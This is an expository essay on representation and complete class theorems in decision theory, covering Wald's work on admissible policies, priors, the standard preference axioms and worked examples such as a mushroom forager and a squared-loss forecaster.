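# Representation theorems for an agent's whole preference ordering over policies

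## Policies, orderings over policies, and what a representation theorem says

In decision theory, a representation theorem is a proof that an agent's preferences satisfy stated axioms exactly when a formula of a stated kind reproduces them. The usual formula is expected utility, which scores each option by the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and ranks options from highest score to lowest. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem of this kind in the 1940s, for options that come with known probabilities. Leonard Savage proved another in 1954 that derives the probabilities from the preferences.

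The options in a representation theorem can be policies, as well as holidays or bets. A policy is a rule that fixes an action for everything the agent might observe. An ordering over policies specifies which of any two policies the agent prefers, or that it is indifferent between them. Complete class theorems, which come from statistics, link single policies to probabilities. If no available policy is at least as good as a given policy in every possible world and better in at least one, then the given policy is the best choice under some assignment of probabilities to the worlds. These theorems do not determine how the agent ranks the policies it turned down, which is a question about the ordering as a whole.

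### Worlds, observations and policies

A world is one way the environment could be. The agent does not know which world is actual, but it may receive an observation, and the probability of each observation depends on the world. Statisticians call a policy a decision rule. The MIT lecture notes *Decision Theory* (2003) define it as a function d from observations to actions, so a statistician who sees x takes action d(x). For an agent that acts repeatedly, the whole history so far replaces the single observation. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy as a function from the past history and the latest observation to a probability distribution over actions.

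Suppose a forager finds a mushroom, which is edible in one world and poisonous in the other. Nine in ten edible mushrooms of this sort have brown caps, and so do two in ten poisonous ones; the rest have white caps. The forager can eat the mushroom or leave it. Two observations and two actions make four policies. Let eating an edible mushroom have utility 10, eating a poisonous one −40, and leaving it 0. The policy "eat if brown, leave if white" then has expected utility 0.9 × 10 = 9 in the edible world and 0.2 × (−40) = −8 in the poisonous one. The pair (9, −8) is the policy's utility vector, the list of its expected utilities with one number for each world. Always eating has the vector (10, −40), never eating has (0, 0), and the perverse policy of eating only white caps has (1, −32). In general, the entry for policy π in world w is

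u(π, w) = Σₒ P(o | w) · U(w, π(o)),

where the sum runs over the observations o and U(w, a) is the utility of action a in world w.

The forager's opinion about how likely the mushroom is to be poisonous is a prior, a probability distribution over the worlds. It does not affect these numbers and is used only to reduce the vector to a single score.

The essay *Complete Class* first assumes the utilities within each world, in the form of a loss function (utility with the sign reversed). It then suggests that one could start with only a preference ranking within each world and derive the utilities using the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

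A mixed policy is a policy chosen at random from several with fixed probabilities. Its utility vector is the average of theirs, weighted by those probabilities. The randomised rule in the MIT notes instead draws an action at random after the observation. With a single observation, the two methods reach the same utility vectors, because the averages depend only on the probability of each action after each possible observation. An option set is the set of policies available to the agent on one occasion, and it matters whether that set contains the mixed policies.

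### Three policies and a prior

*Complete Class* illustrates its argument with two worlds and options that have these utility vectors:

A = (2, 2), B = (1, 10), C = (10, 1).

In the essay, A, B and C are plain actions without observations, but the same vectors could belong to elaborate policies, and what follows applies either way. A is safe but yields little. B does very well in world 2 and badly in world 1, and C does the reverse. A fair coin toss between B and C has the vector (5.5, 5.5), so an agent that can toss the coin does better than A in either world.

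The policies rank C, A, B in world 1 and B, A, C in world 2. *Statistical decision theory* (Kasy, 2026) lists three ways to combine such conflicting rankings into one. The first ranks one policy above another only if it dominates the other, doing at least as well in every world and better in some. Without the mixtures, this leaves A, B and C unranked against each other. The second compares each policy's worst case, and puts A (worst case 2) above B and C (worst case 1 each). The third takes a weighted average across worlds, with the prior as the weights.

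Let p be the prior probability of world 1, so that world 2 has probability 1 − p. Then A scores 2 whatever p is. B scores p × 1 + (1 − p) × 10 = 10 − 9p, and C scores p × 10 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 + 9p. An agent with p = 2/3 gives A, B and C the scores 2, 4 and 7, and so prefers C to B and B to A. As p moves from 0 to 1 the ranking changes at three points:

| Prior on world 1 | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
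| p < 1/9 | B, A, C |
| p = 1/9 | B, then A and C level |
| 1/9 < p < 1/2 | B, C, A |
| p = 1/2 | B and C level, then A |
| 1/2 < p < 8/9 | C, B, A |
| p = 8/9 | C, then A and B level |
| p > 8/9 | C, A, B |

Policy A never ranks first under any prior, so the two strict rankings with A on top, out of six possible for three policies, don't correspond to any prior. A can come second if the agent is confident enough about which world it is in.

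The prior also ranks every mixture of the three policies, since a mixture's score is the weighted average of their scores. On a graph with utility in world 1 on the horizontal axis and utility in world 2 on the vertical axis, policies with equal scores lie on a straight line, and all such lines are parallel, with slope −p/(1 − p). When p = 2/3, the slope is −2, so the agent gives up one unit of utility in world 1 only for at least two units in world 2.

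### What one could know about an agent

So far we have started with a prior and derived the ordering from it. A representation theorem instead starts with facts about the agent and derives the prior from them, and the choice of facts matters a good deal.

A single choice gives the least evidence about an agent's preference ordering. The agent could take A, B or C, and it took C. Priors of 2/3 and 0.9 both explain this choice, but the agent ranks B above A at 2/3 (4 against 2) and A above B at 0.9 (2 against 1.9). *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler example of how knowing the best option can leave the rest of the ordering open. In a small grid with a goal square and a fire square, someone might describe the task as reaching the goal as quickly as possible. That description identifies the best behaviour but doesn't distinguish walking straight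 into the fire from standing still at the start, although anyone setting the task would presumably care about the difference. The paper therefore allows richer definitions of a task, such as a set of acceptable policies or a partial ordering over policies.

We can learn more about an agent's ordering from its choices across many option sets than from a single choice. If it chooses C from {A, B, C}, its choice from {A, B} then shows how it ranks the other two. Dean's *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization* takes as data what a person chooses from every non-empty subset of the options, which for three options means seven subsets. Such choices may not fit any ordering. For example, the agent might choose only C from {A, B, C} and then only B from {B, C}. One of Dean's two conditions rules this out by requiring that an option chosen from a larger set also be among the choices from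 any smaller set that contains it. The essay *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* starts with even weaker assumptions. Its agents choose from lists of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), and it initially allows any function from lists to actions, including one that picks the action with expected value closest to 12.

The full ordering contains the most information. Dean describes it as a questionnaire in which the person says, for every pair of options, whether they like the first at least as much as the second. The questionnaire can include options that nobody could actually give the person, so it covers more than observed choices can.

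There is disagreement about what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), revealed preference theory, which is popular among economists, holds that preferences are just choices or dispositions to choose. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On the first view, the full ordering is hardly separate evidence from choices across all option sets. On the second, an agent that has only ever chosen C can still have a definite preference between A and B.

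### Axioms, formula and uniqueness clause

A representation theorem for an ordering combines axioms on the ordering with a formula that contains unknowns, such as a prior or a utility function. According to the theorem, the axioms hold if and only if some values of the unknowns make the formula reproduce the ordering. The theorem usually also includes a uniqueness clause, which specifies how much freedom remains in choosing those values.

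The simplest theorem concerns finitely many options and does not involve probability. An ordering of them is complete and transitive (both terms are explained below) if and only if there is a function u such that the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y). "Weakly prefers" means prefers or is indifferent. The function u is unique only up to a strictly increasing transformation, meaning that any such transformation of u represents the ordering equally well. If the agent ranks C above B and B above A, then C, B and A can be assigned 7, 4 and 2, or 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 10 and −100. The first set therefore does not show that C is nearly twice as good as B.

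Mixed policies considerably narrow the choice of numbers that can represent the ordering. The agent with p = 2/3 is indifferent between B and a mixed policy that picks C with probability 0.4 and A with probability 0.6, because 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 2 = 4. If a mixture's score must be the probability-weighted average of its parts' scores, B must lie two fifths of the way from A to C, which rules out the numbers 3, 2 and 1. Only the zero point and the unit remain free. Likewise, in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, utility is unique up to a positive linear transformation, so u can be replaced only by au + b, where a is positive and b is any number.

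If the utility vectors are already known, the same indifference also determines the prior. The mixed policy has the vector (5.2, 1.6), so it scores 1.6 + 3.6p, while B scores 10 − 9p. The two are equal only at p = 2/3. The ranking C, B, A alone leaves p anywhere between 1/2 and 8/9. Economists use the term "identification" for the question of how far the data determine quantities that nobody observes directly.

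Such theorems are interesting partly because the formula compresses the ordering so much. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) notes that under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, one number per outcome is enough to encode preferences over uncountably many lotteries. In the example, once the three vectors are given, the single number p encodes the ranking of every mixture of A, B and C.

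A formula that reproduces an agent's preference ordering need not describe the agent's psychology. On the orthodox view described in Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, preference over acts is fundamental, and probabilities and utilities are not fundamentally real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concedes that an agent could satisfy Savage's axioms while its actual beliefs and desires were quite different from the derived ones, and that some other formula might match its psychology better. The notes still count inference to the best explanation in favour of the realist reading, on which the derived beliefs and desires are the agent's actual ones. This report needs only the weaker reading, that the agent ranks policies as if it had this prior and maximised this utility.

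### The four standard axioms

Completeness requires that, for any two policies, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. This allows indifference. As Bowling and colleagues point out, someone equally satisfied with an apple and a banana meets the axiom. Someone with no view on how justice compares with mercy does not. Ranking by dominance alone also violates completeness because it can leave policies unranked, as it did with A, B and C.

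Transitivity requires that an agent which weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z also weakly prefers X to Z. This excludes cycles, such as preferring B to A, C to B and A to C. The standard defence is the money pump: an agent with these cyclic preferences will trade A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to get A back. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives this as the reason to accept the axiom. *Complete Class* gives this argument less weight because it relies on a hypothetical exploiter and an agent that fails to notice what is happening to it.

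Independence requires that mixing two policies with the same third policy, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) explains this as a two-stage process that starts with a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the decision makes no difference, and if it lands tails, the agent faces the original comparison, so the original preference should stand. The worst-case ranking violates independence. It treats B and C as equal because each has a worst case of 1. But an equal mixture of B and C gives (5.5, 5.5), with a worst case of 5.5, while mixing C with itself just gives C, so the ranking now prefers the first mixture to the second.

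People violate independence too. In a version of the economist Maurice Allais's 1953 example, one of 100 numbered tickets is drawn at random. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. If the $2,400 on tickets 35 to 100 is replaced by nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble, although the change affects only a part that the two options share. Whether this is a mistake is still in dispute. Kasy finds independence more open to debate than the demand to avoid dominated policies.

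Continuity requires that if the agent ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. The mixture of C and A that matched B is an example. An agent that ranks policies by how they do in world 1, and uses world 2 only to break ties, violates continuity. It ranks C above A above B. A mixture that picks C with probability q and B otherwise does worse than A in world 1 when q is below 1/9 and better when q is above 1/9. At exactly 1/9 the two tie in world 1 and the mixture wins the tie-break, 9 to 2, so no q makes the agent indifferent. This agent satisfies the other three axioms.

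Some people find continuity unreasonable because they would not risk death, however small the chance, for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

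## The complete class theorems, 1939 to the 1950s

By the late 1930s statisticians had separate bodies of theory for estimation, such as guessing an average from a sample, and for testing hypotheses. According to the entry *Abraham Wald* (2008) in the *International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences*, Wald was the first to treat both formally as cases of one problem, making decisions under uncertainty. He published the general scheme in 1939.

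Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) gives the example of a buyer who must accept or reject a lot of manufactured units. Accepting is better if the share of defective units is below some value, and rejecting is better otherwise. Inspecting every unit costs too much, so the buyer decides from a sample. In the terms used so far, each possible share of defective units is a world and the sample is the observation. One policy is to accept the lot if a sample of fifty contains at most two defective units. Lowering the limit to one makes the buyer less likely to accept a bad lot but more likely to reject a good one, so neither policy is better in every world.

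Wald scored a policy in each world by its risk, which is the expected loss plus the expected cost of collecting the data. Averaging these risks across worlds requires a prior, but Wald wrote that in many problems one cannot postulate a prior at all, and that where one can, the experimenter usually doesn't know it. For such cases he thought it reasonable to choose a minimax policy, which makes the worst-case risk as small as possible. He used von Neumann's theory of games to treat the problem as a game in which Nature picks the world and the experimenter picks the policy, though he admitted that Nature hardly wishes to make the experimenter lose.

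Priors came into this theory as mathematical tools. Under weak conditions, a minimax policy also has the highest average under the least favourable prior, which is the prior that makes this highest average as low as possible. For example, if world 1 has probability p, the vectors B = (1, 10) and C = (10, 1) from the previous section average 10 − 9p and 1 + 9p. The larger of these is smallest at p = 1/2, where both equal 5.5, and the even mixture of B and C guarantees 5.5 in both worlds.

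Wald credits the statistician Erich Lehmann with the concept of a complete class and with the first theorem about one, which covered tests of a hypothesis about a single parameter. Wald soon proved a much more general result in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), which concerns the class of policies that are best under some prior. Under weak conditions, for any policy outside this class, some policy inside it does at least as well in every world. A statistician without a prior can therefore consider only policies in this class without doing worse in any world.

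### Dominance, admissibility and complete classes

The theorems use four definitions, stated here with the expected utilities u(π, w), which are risks with the sign reversed:

- Policy π′ dominates π if u(π′, w) ≥ u(π, w) in every world w and u(π′, w) > u(π, w) in at least one.
- A policy is admissible if no available policy dominates it.
- A set of policies is a complete class if, for every available policy outside the set, some policy inside it dominates that policy.
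- A policy π is Bayes-optimal for a prior p if Σ p(w) u(π, w) ≥ Σ p(w) u(π′, w) for every available policy π′, where the sums run over the worlds.

One of Wald's examples of dominance concerns nine normally distributed readings with variance 1 and an unknown mean. The statistician must judge whether the mean is negative. A wrong judgment has a loss of 1, or 0 if the mean is very close to zero. Under one policy, the statistician judges the mean negative if the average of the readings is negative; under another, if at least five of the readings are. If the true mean is 0.5, the first policy gives the wrong answer about 7% of the time and the second about 11%. The first has a lower expected loss for every mean at which errors carry a loss, and the two tie for the rest, so using the average dominates counting signs.

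A complete class may contain bad policies. The set of all policies, for example, is complete because nothing lies outside it. But a complete class must contain every admissible policy, because every policy outside the class is dominated and no admissible policy is. Wald calls a complete class minimal if no smaller part of it is complete, and he shows that a minimal complete class, if one exists, consists of exactly the admissible policies. Suppose such a class contained an inadmissible policy π. Some policy dominates π, and that policy is either in the class or dominated by a policy in the class. Either way, the class contains a policy that dominates π and everything that π dominates. The class would still be complete without π, so it was not minimal.

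Sometimes no minimal complete class exists. For example, if an agent may name any positive whole number n and receives 1 − 1/n in every world, naming n + 1 always beats naming n, so no policy is admissible. The finite theorem avoids this by assuming finitely many pure policies, meaning policies that are not mixtures of others.

### The finite theorem and its proof

If there are finitely many worlds and finitely many pure policies, and the agent may use any mixture of those policies, then every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. The proof finds the prior geometrically, using a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two worlds, a plane when there are three, and its higher-dimensional equivalent when there are more.

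**Step 1.** Let S be the set of utility vectors of all mixed policies. S is convex, meaning it contains the segment between any two of its points. This is because choosing at random between two mixed policies is itself a mixed policy, whose vector lies on the segment between theirs. S is also closed, so it includes its boundary. For A = (2, 2), B and C, S is the triangle with those corners.

**Step 2.** Let u* be the utility vector of an admissible policy, and let Q be the set of all vectors, available or not, that dominate u*. With two worlds, Q is the quadrant above and to the right of u*, including its edges but not u* itself. Q is convex too, because an average of two vectors that dominate u* also dominates it. Since u* is admissible, S and Q have no point in common.

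**Step 3.** The separating hyperplane theorem applies to any two disjoint convex sets in a finite-dimensional space. It gives a nonzero vector n and a number c such that n · s ≤ c for every s in S and n · v ≥ c for every v in Q. Here n · s is the sum of the entries of s, each multiplied by the matching entry of n. The vector n is normal (perpendicular) to the hyperplane.

**Step 4.** No entry of n is negative. Raising u* by any amount t > 0 in a single world w gives a vector in Q. If the entry of n for w were negative, a large enough t would make the product less than c, which contradicts Step 3.

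**Step 5.** The vector u* lies on the hyperplane. It belongs to S, so n · u* ≤ c. It is also the limit of vectors in Q as t shrinks to zero, so n · u* ≥ c.

**Step 6.** Dividing n by the sum of its entries gives a vector p whose entries are nonnegative and sum to 1, so p is a prior. For every s in S we have p · s ≤ p · u*, which means u* has the highest expected utility under p.

In the example, the argument fails for A at Step 2. Every mixture of B and C that gives B a probability between 1/9 and 8/9 dominates A, so Q and S overlap. Now let u* instead be the vector of the even mixture of B and C, (5.5, 5.5). The only line that separates S from Q is the one through B and C, on which the two utilities add up to 11. Its normal vector is (1, 1), and dividing by 2 gives the prior (1/2, 1/2), under which B and C have equal expected utility.

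Many lines work for the corner B, so the proof could produce any prior with p between 0 and 1/2. The theorem also needs the mixtures, because without them A would be admissible even though no prior ranks it first.

The Bayes-optimal policies also form a complete class. Suppose a policy is not Bayes-optimal for any prior, and so is inadmissible by the theorem. Among the vectors in S that are at least as good as its own in every world, let v be one with the largest total utility, which exists because S is closed and bounded. No vector in S dominates v, since it would also be at least as good as the original policy's vector in every world and would have a larger total than v. So v belongs to an admissible policy, which is Bayes-optimal by the theorem and dominates the original policy.

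The forager's four policies illustrate the theorem with observations. Eating only brown-capped mushrooms, with the vector (9, −8), dominates eating only white-capped ones, with (1, −32). Each of the other three is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Never eating is best if the prior probability that the mushroom is edible is at most 8/17 (about 0.47), eating only brown caps is best from 8/17 to 32/33 (about 0.97), and always eating is best above 32/33.

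Wald works out the corresponding case for a statistician choosing between two hypotheses, where every wrong choice has a loss of 1. Under a Bayes-optimal policy, the statistician computes how many times more probable the data are under the second hypothesis than under the first. The statistician accepts the second hypothesis if this ratio exceeds a cutoff equal to the prior probability of the first hypothesis divided by that of the second. Policies of this form, with all possible cutoffs, make up a complete class. A statistician with no prior still has to pick a cutoff, but can ignore policies of any other form.

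### Priors that rule out a world

If a prior gives some world probability zero, a Bayes-optimal policy can be inadmissible. If we add D = (10, 0) to the example, an agent that is certain of world 1 gives both C and D the score 10. D is then among its best policies, although C dominates D.

Priors that give every world positive probability exclude such cases. Suppose that π is Bayes-optimal for a positive prior p and that some policy π′ dominates π. Then p(w) u(π′, w) is at least p(w) u(π, w) in every world and strictly larger in at least one. The sum over worlds is therefore larger for π′ than for π, which contradicts the optimality of π. So every policy that is Bayes-optimal for a positive prior is admissible.

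A positive prior is sufficient for a Bayes-optimal policy to be admissible, but not necessary. Wald points out that if all the Bayes-optimal policies for a prior have the same risk as one another in each world, they are admissible even if the prior gives some worlds zero probability. For example, before we added D, C was the only optimal policy for an agent certain of world 1, and it is admissible.

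Abram Demski claimed in the first version of *Complete Class* that every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for some positive prior, and Jessica Taylor replied with a counterexample. A forecaster must state a probability q that a coin will land heads. The loss is (1 − q)² on heads and q² on tails. (Taylor's comment swaps these losses, apparently by mistake, since her argument needs a forecast of 0 to have its smallest loss on tails.) Always forecasting 0 is admissible, because any other forecast, mixed or not, has a positive expected loss on tails, but it is not Bayes-optimal for any positive prior.

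Let h be the forecaster's prior probability of heads. The expected loss of a forecast q is h(1 − q)² + (1 − h)q², and setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = h. The best forecast is therefore the forecaster's own probability, and forecasting 0 is optimal only if h = 0. At h = 0.01, for instance, a forecast of 0 has an expected loss of 0.01, while a forecast of 0.01 has an expected loss of 0.0099, so this prior is ruled out.

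Demski accepted the objection and traced his error to his use of the separating hyperplane theorem, which gives ≤ where he had assumed <. With a strict inequality, raising u* in any one world would have to raise the score, so every entry of the normal vector would be positive. But disjoint convex sets can touch. Border (2016), in *Separating Hyperplane Theorems*, cuts the plane along a horizontal line and gives the left half of the line to the lower part and the right half to the upper part. The two parts are disjoint and convex, but the only line that separates them contains points of both. In the forecasting problem, the boundary of S is a smooth curve that becomes flat at the forecast of 0. The only separating line there is horizontal, so its normal vector gives heads zero weight.

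The counterexample depends on a continuum of forecasts. If the forecaster may use only whole percentages, 0 beats 0.01 as long as h < 0.005, so 0 is optimal for some positive priors. With steps of size d, the threshold is d/2, so the range of suitable positive priors shrinks as the grid gets finer and disappears in the continuum.

Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved the general theorem behind this in 1953. In any closed convex set of utility vectors, each admissible vector is a limit of vectors that are optimal for positive priors. In Taylor's example, the forecasts 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on are each optimal for a positive prior, and their utility vectors approach that of the forecast 0. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes the same theorem for a society, with people in place of worlds and welfare weights in place of probabilities.

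With finitely many pure policies, taking limits adds no new vectors. Che and colleagues give a short argument, which uses the fact that S is then a polytope, a shape with flat sides. The vectors optimal for a given positive prior form a face of S, which may be a corner, an edge, a larger flat side or, if all vectors tie, the whole of S. A polytope has only finitely many faces, and each face contains its own limit points. The set of vectors optimal for some positive prior is therefore a finite union of closed sets, so it is closed. Every admissible vector is a limit of vectors in this set, so it is also optimal for some positive prior.

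So a policy in a finite problem is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some positive prior. After Taylor's objection, Demski suspected that his claim might still hold when the set of actions is finite, but said he did not know how to show it. The 1953 theorem implies that it does hold, given his other assumption that there are finitely many worlds and observations.

For closed convex sets in general, Che and colleagues replace the single prior with a sequence. In the first round the agent keeps only the policies that are best under one prior. In the second it keeps the best of those under another prior, and so on. A policy is admissible if and only if it survives some such sequence whose last prior is positive, and there never need to be more rounds than worlds. An agent certain of world 1 keeps C, D and their mixtures in the first round, and in a second round with equal probabilities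 it keeps only C. A forecaster certain of tails keeps only the forecast 0 in the first round, so that forecast survives any second round.

The sequence is needed because a limit of vectors that are optimal for positive priors can be inadmissible. This cannot happen with two worlds, but it can with three, as Che and colleagues show with an example adapted from Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell. Let S consist of all mixtures of V = (0, 1, 1) and the points (sin t, cos t, 0), where t runs from 0 to some angle below 90 degrees. For t > 0, each of these points is optimal under weights proportional to (sin t, cos t, ε) for small enough positive ε. As t shrinks to 0, the points approach (0, 1, 0), which V dominates.

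### Infinitely many worlds

Most statistical problems have infinitely many worlds, since an unknown average, for example, could be any real number. A good policy may then not be Bayes-optimal for any prior. Suppose a statistician sees one reading x from a normal distribution with variance 1 and must estimate its mean, with squared error as the loss. Reporting x has a risk of 1 whatever the mean is. If the prior for the mean is normal, centred on 0 with variance k, the best estimate is kx/(k + 1), and its average risk is k/(k + 1). Reporting x is therefore worse by 1/(k + 1), which approaches zero as the prior spreads out. No prior makes the difference exactly zero, because that would require a probability distribution spread evenly over the whole number line, which is impossible.

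Wald therefore distinguishes two senses of "Bayes solution". A policy is a Bayes solution in the strict sense if it is optimal for some prior, and in the wide sense if, along some sequence of priors, the gap between its average risk and the lowest possible average risk shrinks to zero. Reporting x is a Bayes solution only in the wide sense.

Wald's general theorem is that, under broad assumptions, any policy with bounded risk that is not a Bayes solution in the wide sense is dominated by one that is. His proof uses game theory instead of the hyperplane argument above. He starts with a bounded-risk policy π₀ that is not a wide-sense Bayes solution. In each world, he subtracts the risk of π₀ from every loss, so that π₀ has zero risk everywhere. The new problem has a minimax policy π₁, whose worst risk cannot exceed zero because π₀ already achieves zero. So on the original scale, π₁ does at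 least as well as π₀ in every world.

It remains to show that π₁ is strictly better in some world. Wald had already proved that minimax policies are Bayes solutions in the wide sense, and subtracting a fixed amount from the risk in each world doesn't change which policies are Bayes solutions in this sense. Since π₁ is such a solution and π₀ is not, their risks must differ in some world. Hence π₁ dominates π₀. With one more assumption, Wald proves the same theorem for strict Bayes solutions.

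Some of Wald's results establish only that a class is essentially complete, meaning that for any policy, the class contains one at least as good in every world. If two admissible policies have identical risks, a complete class must contain both, but an essentially complete class needs only one. Wald shows that, among policies with bounded risk, it is enough to consider those that are optimal for priors concentrated on finitely many worlds, and limits of such policies.

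The requirement that a prior be positive also has to change, because a prior over a continuum of worlds can give each individual world probability zero. Wald instead requires every open set of worlds to have positive probability, which roughly means that no neighbourhood of a world is ruled out. He also limits the number of stages in which the experimenter may collect data, which makes each policy's risk vary continuously with the world. Every policy that is Bayes-optimal for such a prior is then admissible. A policy that dominated it would be strictly better in some world and, by continuity, in a neighbourhood of that world. Because that neighbourhood has positive probability, the dominating policy would have a lower average risk, which contradicts the first policy's Bayes-optimality.

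## What complete class theorems leave undetermined, and why the full ordering is wanted

A complete class theorem starts from one option set and one admissible policy, and it guarantees a prior under which that policy is best. It does not establish that this prior is the agent's own, so it does not justify using the prior to rank all the other policies.

### One choice fits many priors

Suppose the agent chooses C from A = (2, 2), B = (1, 10), C = (10, 1) and their mixtures. Every prior p from 1/2 to 1 fits this choice, but A is better than B under some of these priors and worse under others. If we also learn that the agent is indifferent between A and B, then 2 = 10 − 9p, so p = 8/9. In this example, we learn more about the prior from how the agent compares two rejected policies than from its choice.

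How much a choice reveals about the agent's prior depends on the shape of the set of available utility vectors. A corner such as C fits many priors. A mixture of B and C fits only p = 1/2, but that prior makes all such mixtures equally good, so it doesn't explain why the agent picked this one. If the boundary is a smooth curve, each point on it fits a single prior. A single forecast under the squared loss in Taylor's counterexample therefore reveals the forecaster's probability, provided they minimise expected loss. A forecaster who minimises worst-case loss will forecast 0.5 whatever they believe, and we would wrongly conclude that they think heads and tails equally likely.

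### The prior can change with the option set

With all three policies and their mixtures available, an agent that maximises its worst case picks the even mixture of B and C, which is Bayes-optimal only at p = 1/2.

Without C, the agent can choose only A, B or a mixture of them. A mixture that picks A with probability q and B otherwise has the vector (1 + q, 10 − 8q). Its first entry is never larger than its second, so its worst case is 1 + q, and the agent maximizes this by setting q = 1, which means taking A. That choice is Bayes-optimal only if 2 is at least 10 − 9p, so p must be at least 8/9. By symmetry, the agent also takes A when only A, C and their mixtures are available, which is Bayes-optimal only if p is at most 1/9. Each of the three choices is Bayes-optimal for some prior, but no single prior makes two of them optimal.

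This agent always ranks policies by their worst case. This ordering is complete but violates independence. Economists have since found axioms that characterise orderings of this kind.

Other rules behave similarly. A policy's regret in a world is the highest utility available there minus the policy's utility there, and a minimax-regret agent minimises its largest regret. A reader of *Complete Class* gave another example, from bargaining theory. John Nash's solution maximises the product of the parties' gains, so it always gives an outcome that is best for some weighted sum of utilities, although it is found without using that sum. The reader added that the same criticism applies to Bayesianism, and Demski basically agreed. Nash's rule also applies to A, B and C if we treat the two worlds as two parties who get nothing when they fail to agree. The table allows mixtures throughout.

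| Rule | Choice from A, B, C | Priors that fit | Choice from A, B | Priors that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with p = 2/3 | C | 1/2 to 1 | B | 0 to 8/9 |
| Best worst case | half B, half C | 1/2 | A | 8/9 to 1 |
| Smallest largest regret | half B, half C | 1/2 | 1/9 A, 8/9 B | 8/9 |
| Largest product | half B, half C | 1/2 | 1/8 A, 7/8 B | 8/9 |

The regret rule need not correspond to any ordering. Suppose a minimax-regret agent that cannot randomise is offered only A and B. The largest regret is 8 for A and 1 for B, so the agent chooses B. Adding C raises the highest utility in world 1 from 2 to 10, which raises B's largest regret to 9 and leaves A's at 8. C's largest regret is also 9, so the agent now chooses A. Its preference between A and B depends on whether C is available, even though it never chooses C.

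Ordinary statistical practice provides another example of a shifting prior. Suppose readings have variance 1, and a statistician must decide whether their mean is 0 or 1, with a loss of 1 for a wrong decision. Many statisticians would fix the significance level at 5%, so that they reject a true mean of 0 one time in twenty, whatever the sample size. By Wald's result on likelihood ratios, each such test is Bayes-optimal for some prior. But that prior gives a mean of 0 a probability of about 78% with four readings, 19% with sixteen, and 1.4% with twenty-five.

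A statistician with a constant prior would instead lower the significance level as the sample grows. If both means are equally likely, the best test rejects 0 when the average exceeds 0.5, which wrongly rejects 0 in 15.9% of cases with four readings and in 2.3% with sixteen. *The Behavioral Implications of Statistical Decision Theory* (Furtado 2022) argues the opposite, that a policymaker who prefers different significance levels at different sample sizes fits neither expected utility nor a much broader class of models. The argument compares each preferred test with a hybrid that has that test's error rate in one world and the other preferred test's error rate in the other world. One of these hybrids cannot exist. In the example, it would have to use four readings, wrongly reject 0 only 2.3% of the time and wrongly accept it 15.9% of the time, but a four-reading test that wrongly rejects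 0 so rarely must wrongly accept it at least half the time.

### Utilities within each world

Wald starts by assuming that the statistician has a loss function. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* objects that the complete class theorem therefore assumes much of what a justification of expected utility should establish, namely that agents have utilities and that more utility is always better. Furtado also complains that although Wald's framework is used throughout econometrics, nobody had worked out which preferences over policies are compatible with it.

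*Complete Class* suggests applying the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem within each world. This supplies the utilities, but with a separate zero and unit for each world, and the choice of units affects the prior. Suppose we double all utilities in world 1, so that A = (4, 2), B = (2, 10) and C = (20, 1). This changes no comparison within world 1. But for an agent that is indifferent between A and B, indifference now implies 2 + 2p = 10 − 8p, so p is 0.8 instead of 8/9, even though the agent's preferences are the same. The ranking depends only on each world's probability multiplied by its unit of utility, so the probability has no definite value until we decide how units in different worlds compare.

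Furtado derives the utilities from the ordering itself. His agent ranks pairs of a policy and an experiment that supplies the observations. One of his six axioms requires that if two alternatives lead to the same results in every world but one, their ranking depends only on how they compare in that world. Another requires the agent to rank alternatives by expected utility whenever it knows which world is actual. The six axioms hold exactly when the agent computes an expected utility for each world and then combines these numbers using some continuous function that never falls when one of them rises. The function could be an average weighted by a prior, but it could also be the minimum. So we can derive utilities within worlds without deriving a prior, but only from the agent's whole preference relation.

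*Complete Class* sketches a further derivation that treats coin tosses as part of the world. Each world splits into smaller worlds, one for each way the coins could land, and a mixed policy becomes an ordinary policy that depends on how a coin lands. *Complete Class* claims that any violation of independence is then inadmissible, so independence no longer needs to be an axiom. It also drops continuity, which means utilities may be infinite. The derivation still assumes that the agent has preferences within each smaller world, and splitting worlds makes dominance harder to achieve.

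### When every policy is admissible

*Complete Class* also splits worlds by observation, to avoid assuming how probable each observation is. Each world then determines what is observed. The forager's two worlds become four: edible with a brown cap, edible with a white cap, poisonous with a brown cap, and poisonous with a white cap. In that order, eating only brown caps has the vector (10, 0, −40, 0), and eating only white caps has (0, 10, 0, −40).

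With two worlds, the first policy dominated the second. With four worlds it doesn't, because eating only white caps does better if the mushroom is edible and white, or poisonous and brown. A forager who is nearly certain of being in one of these two worlds should eat only white caps. All four policies and all their mixtures are now admissible, so the theorem no longer rules anything out.

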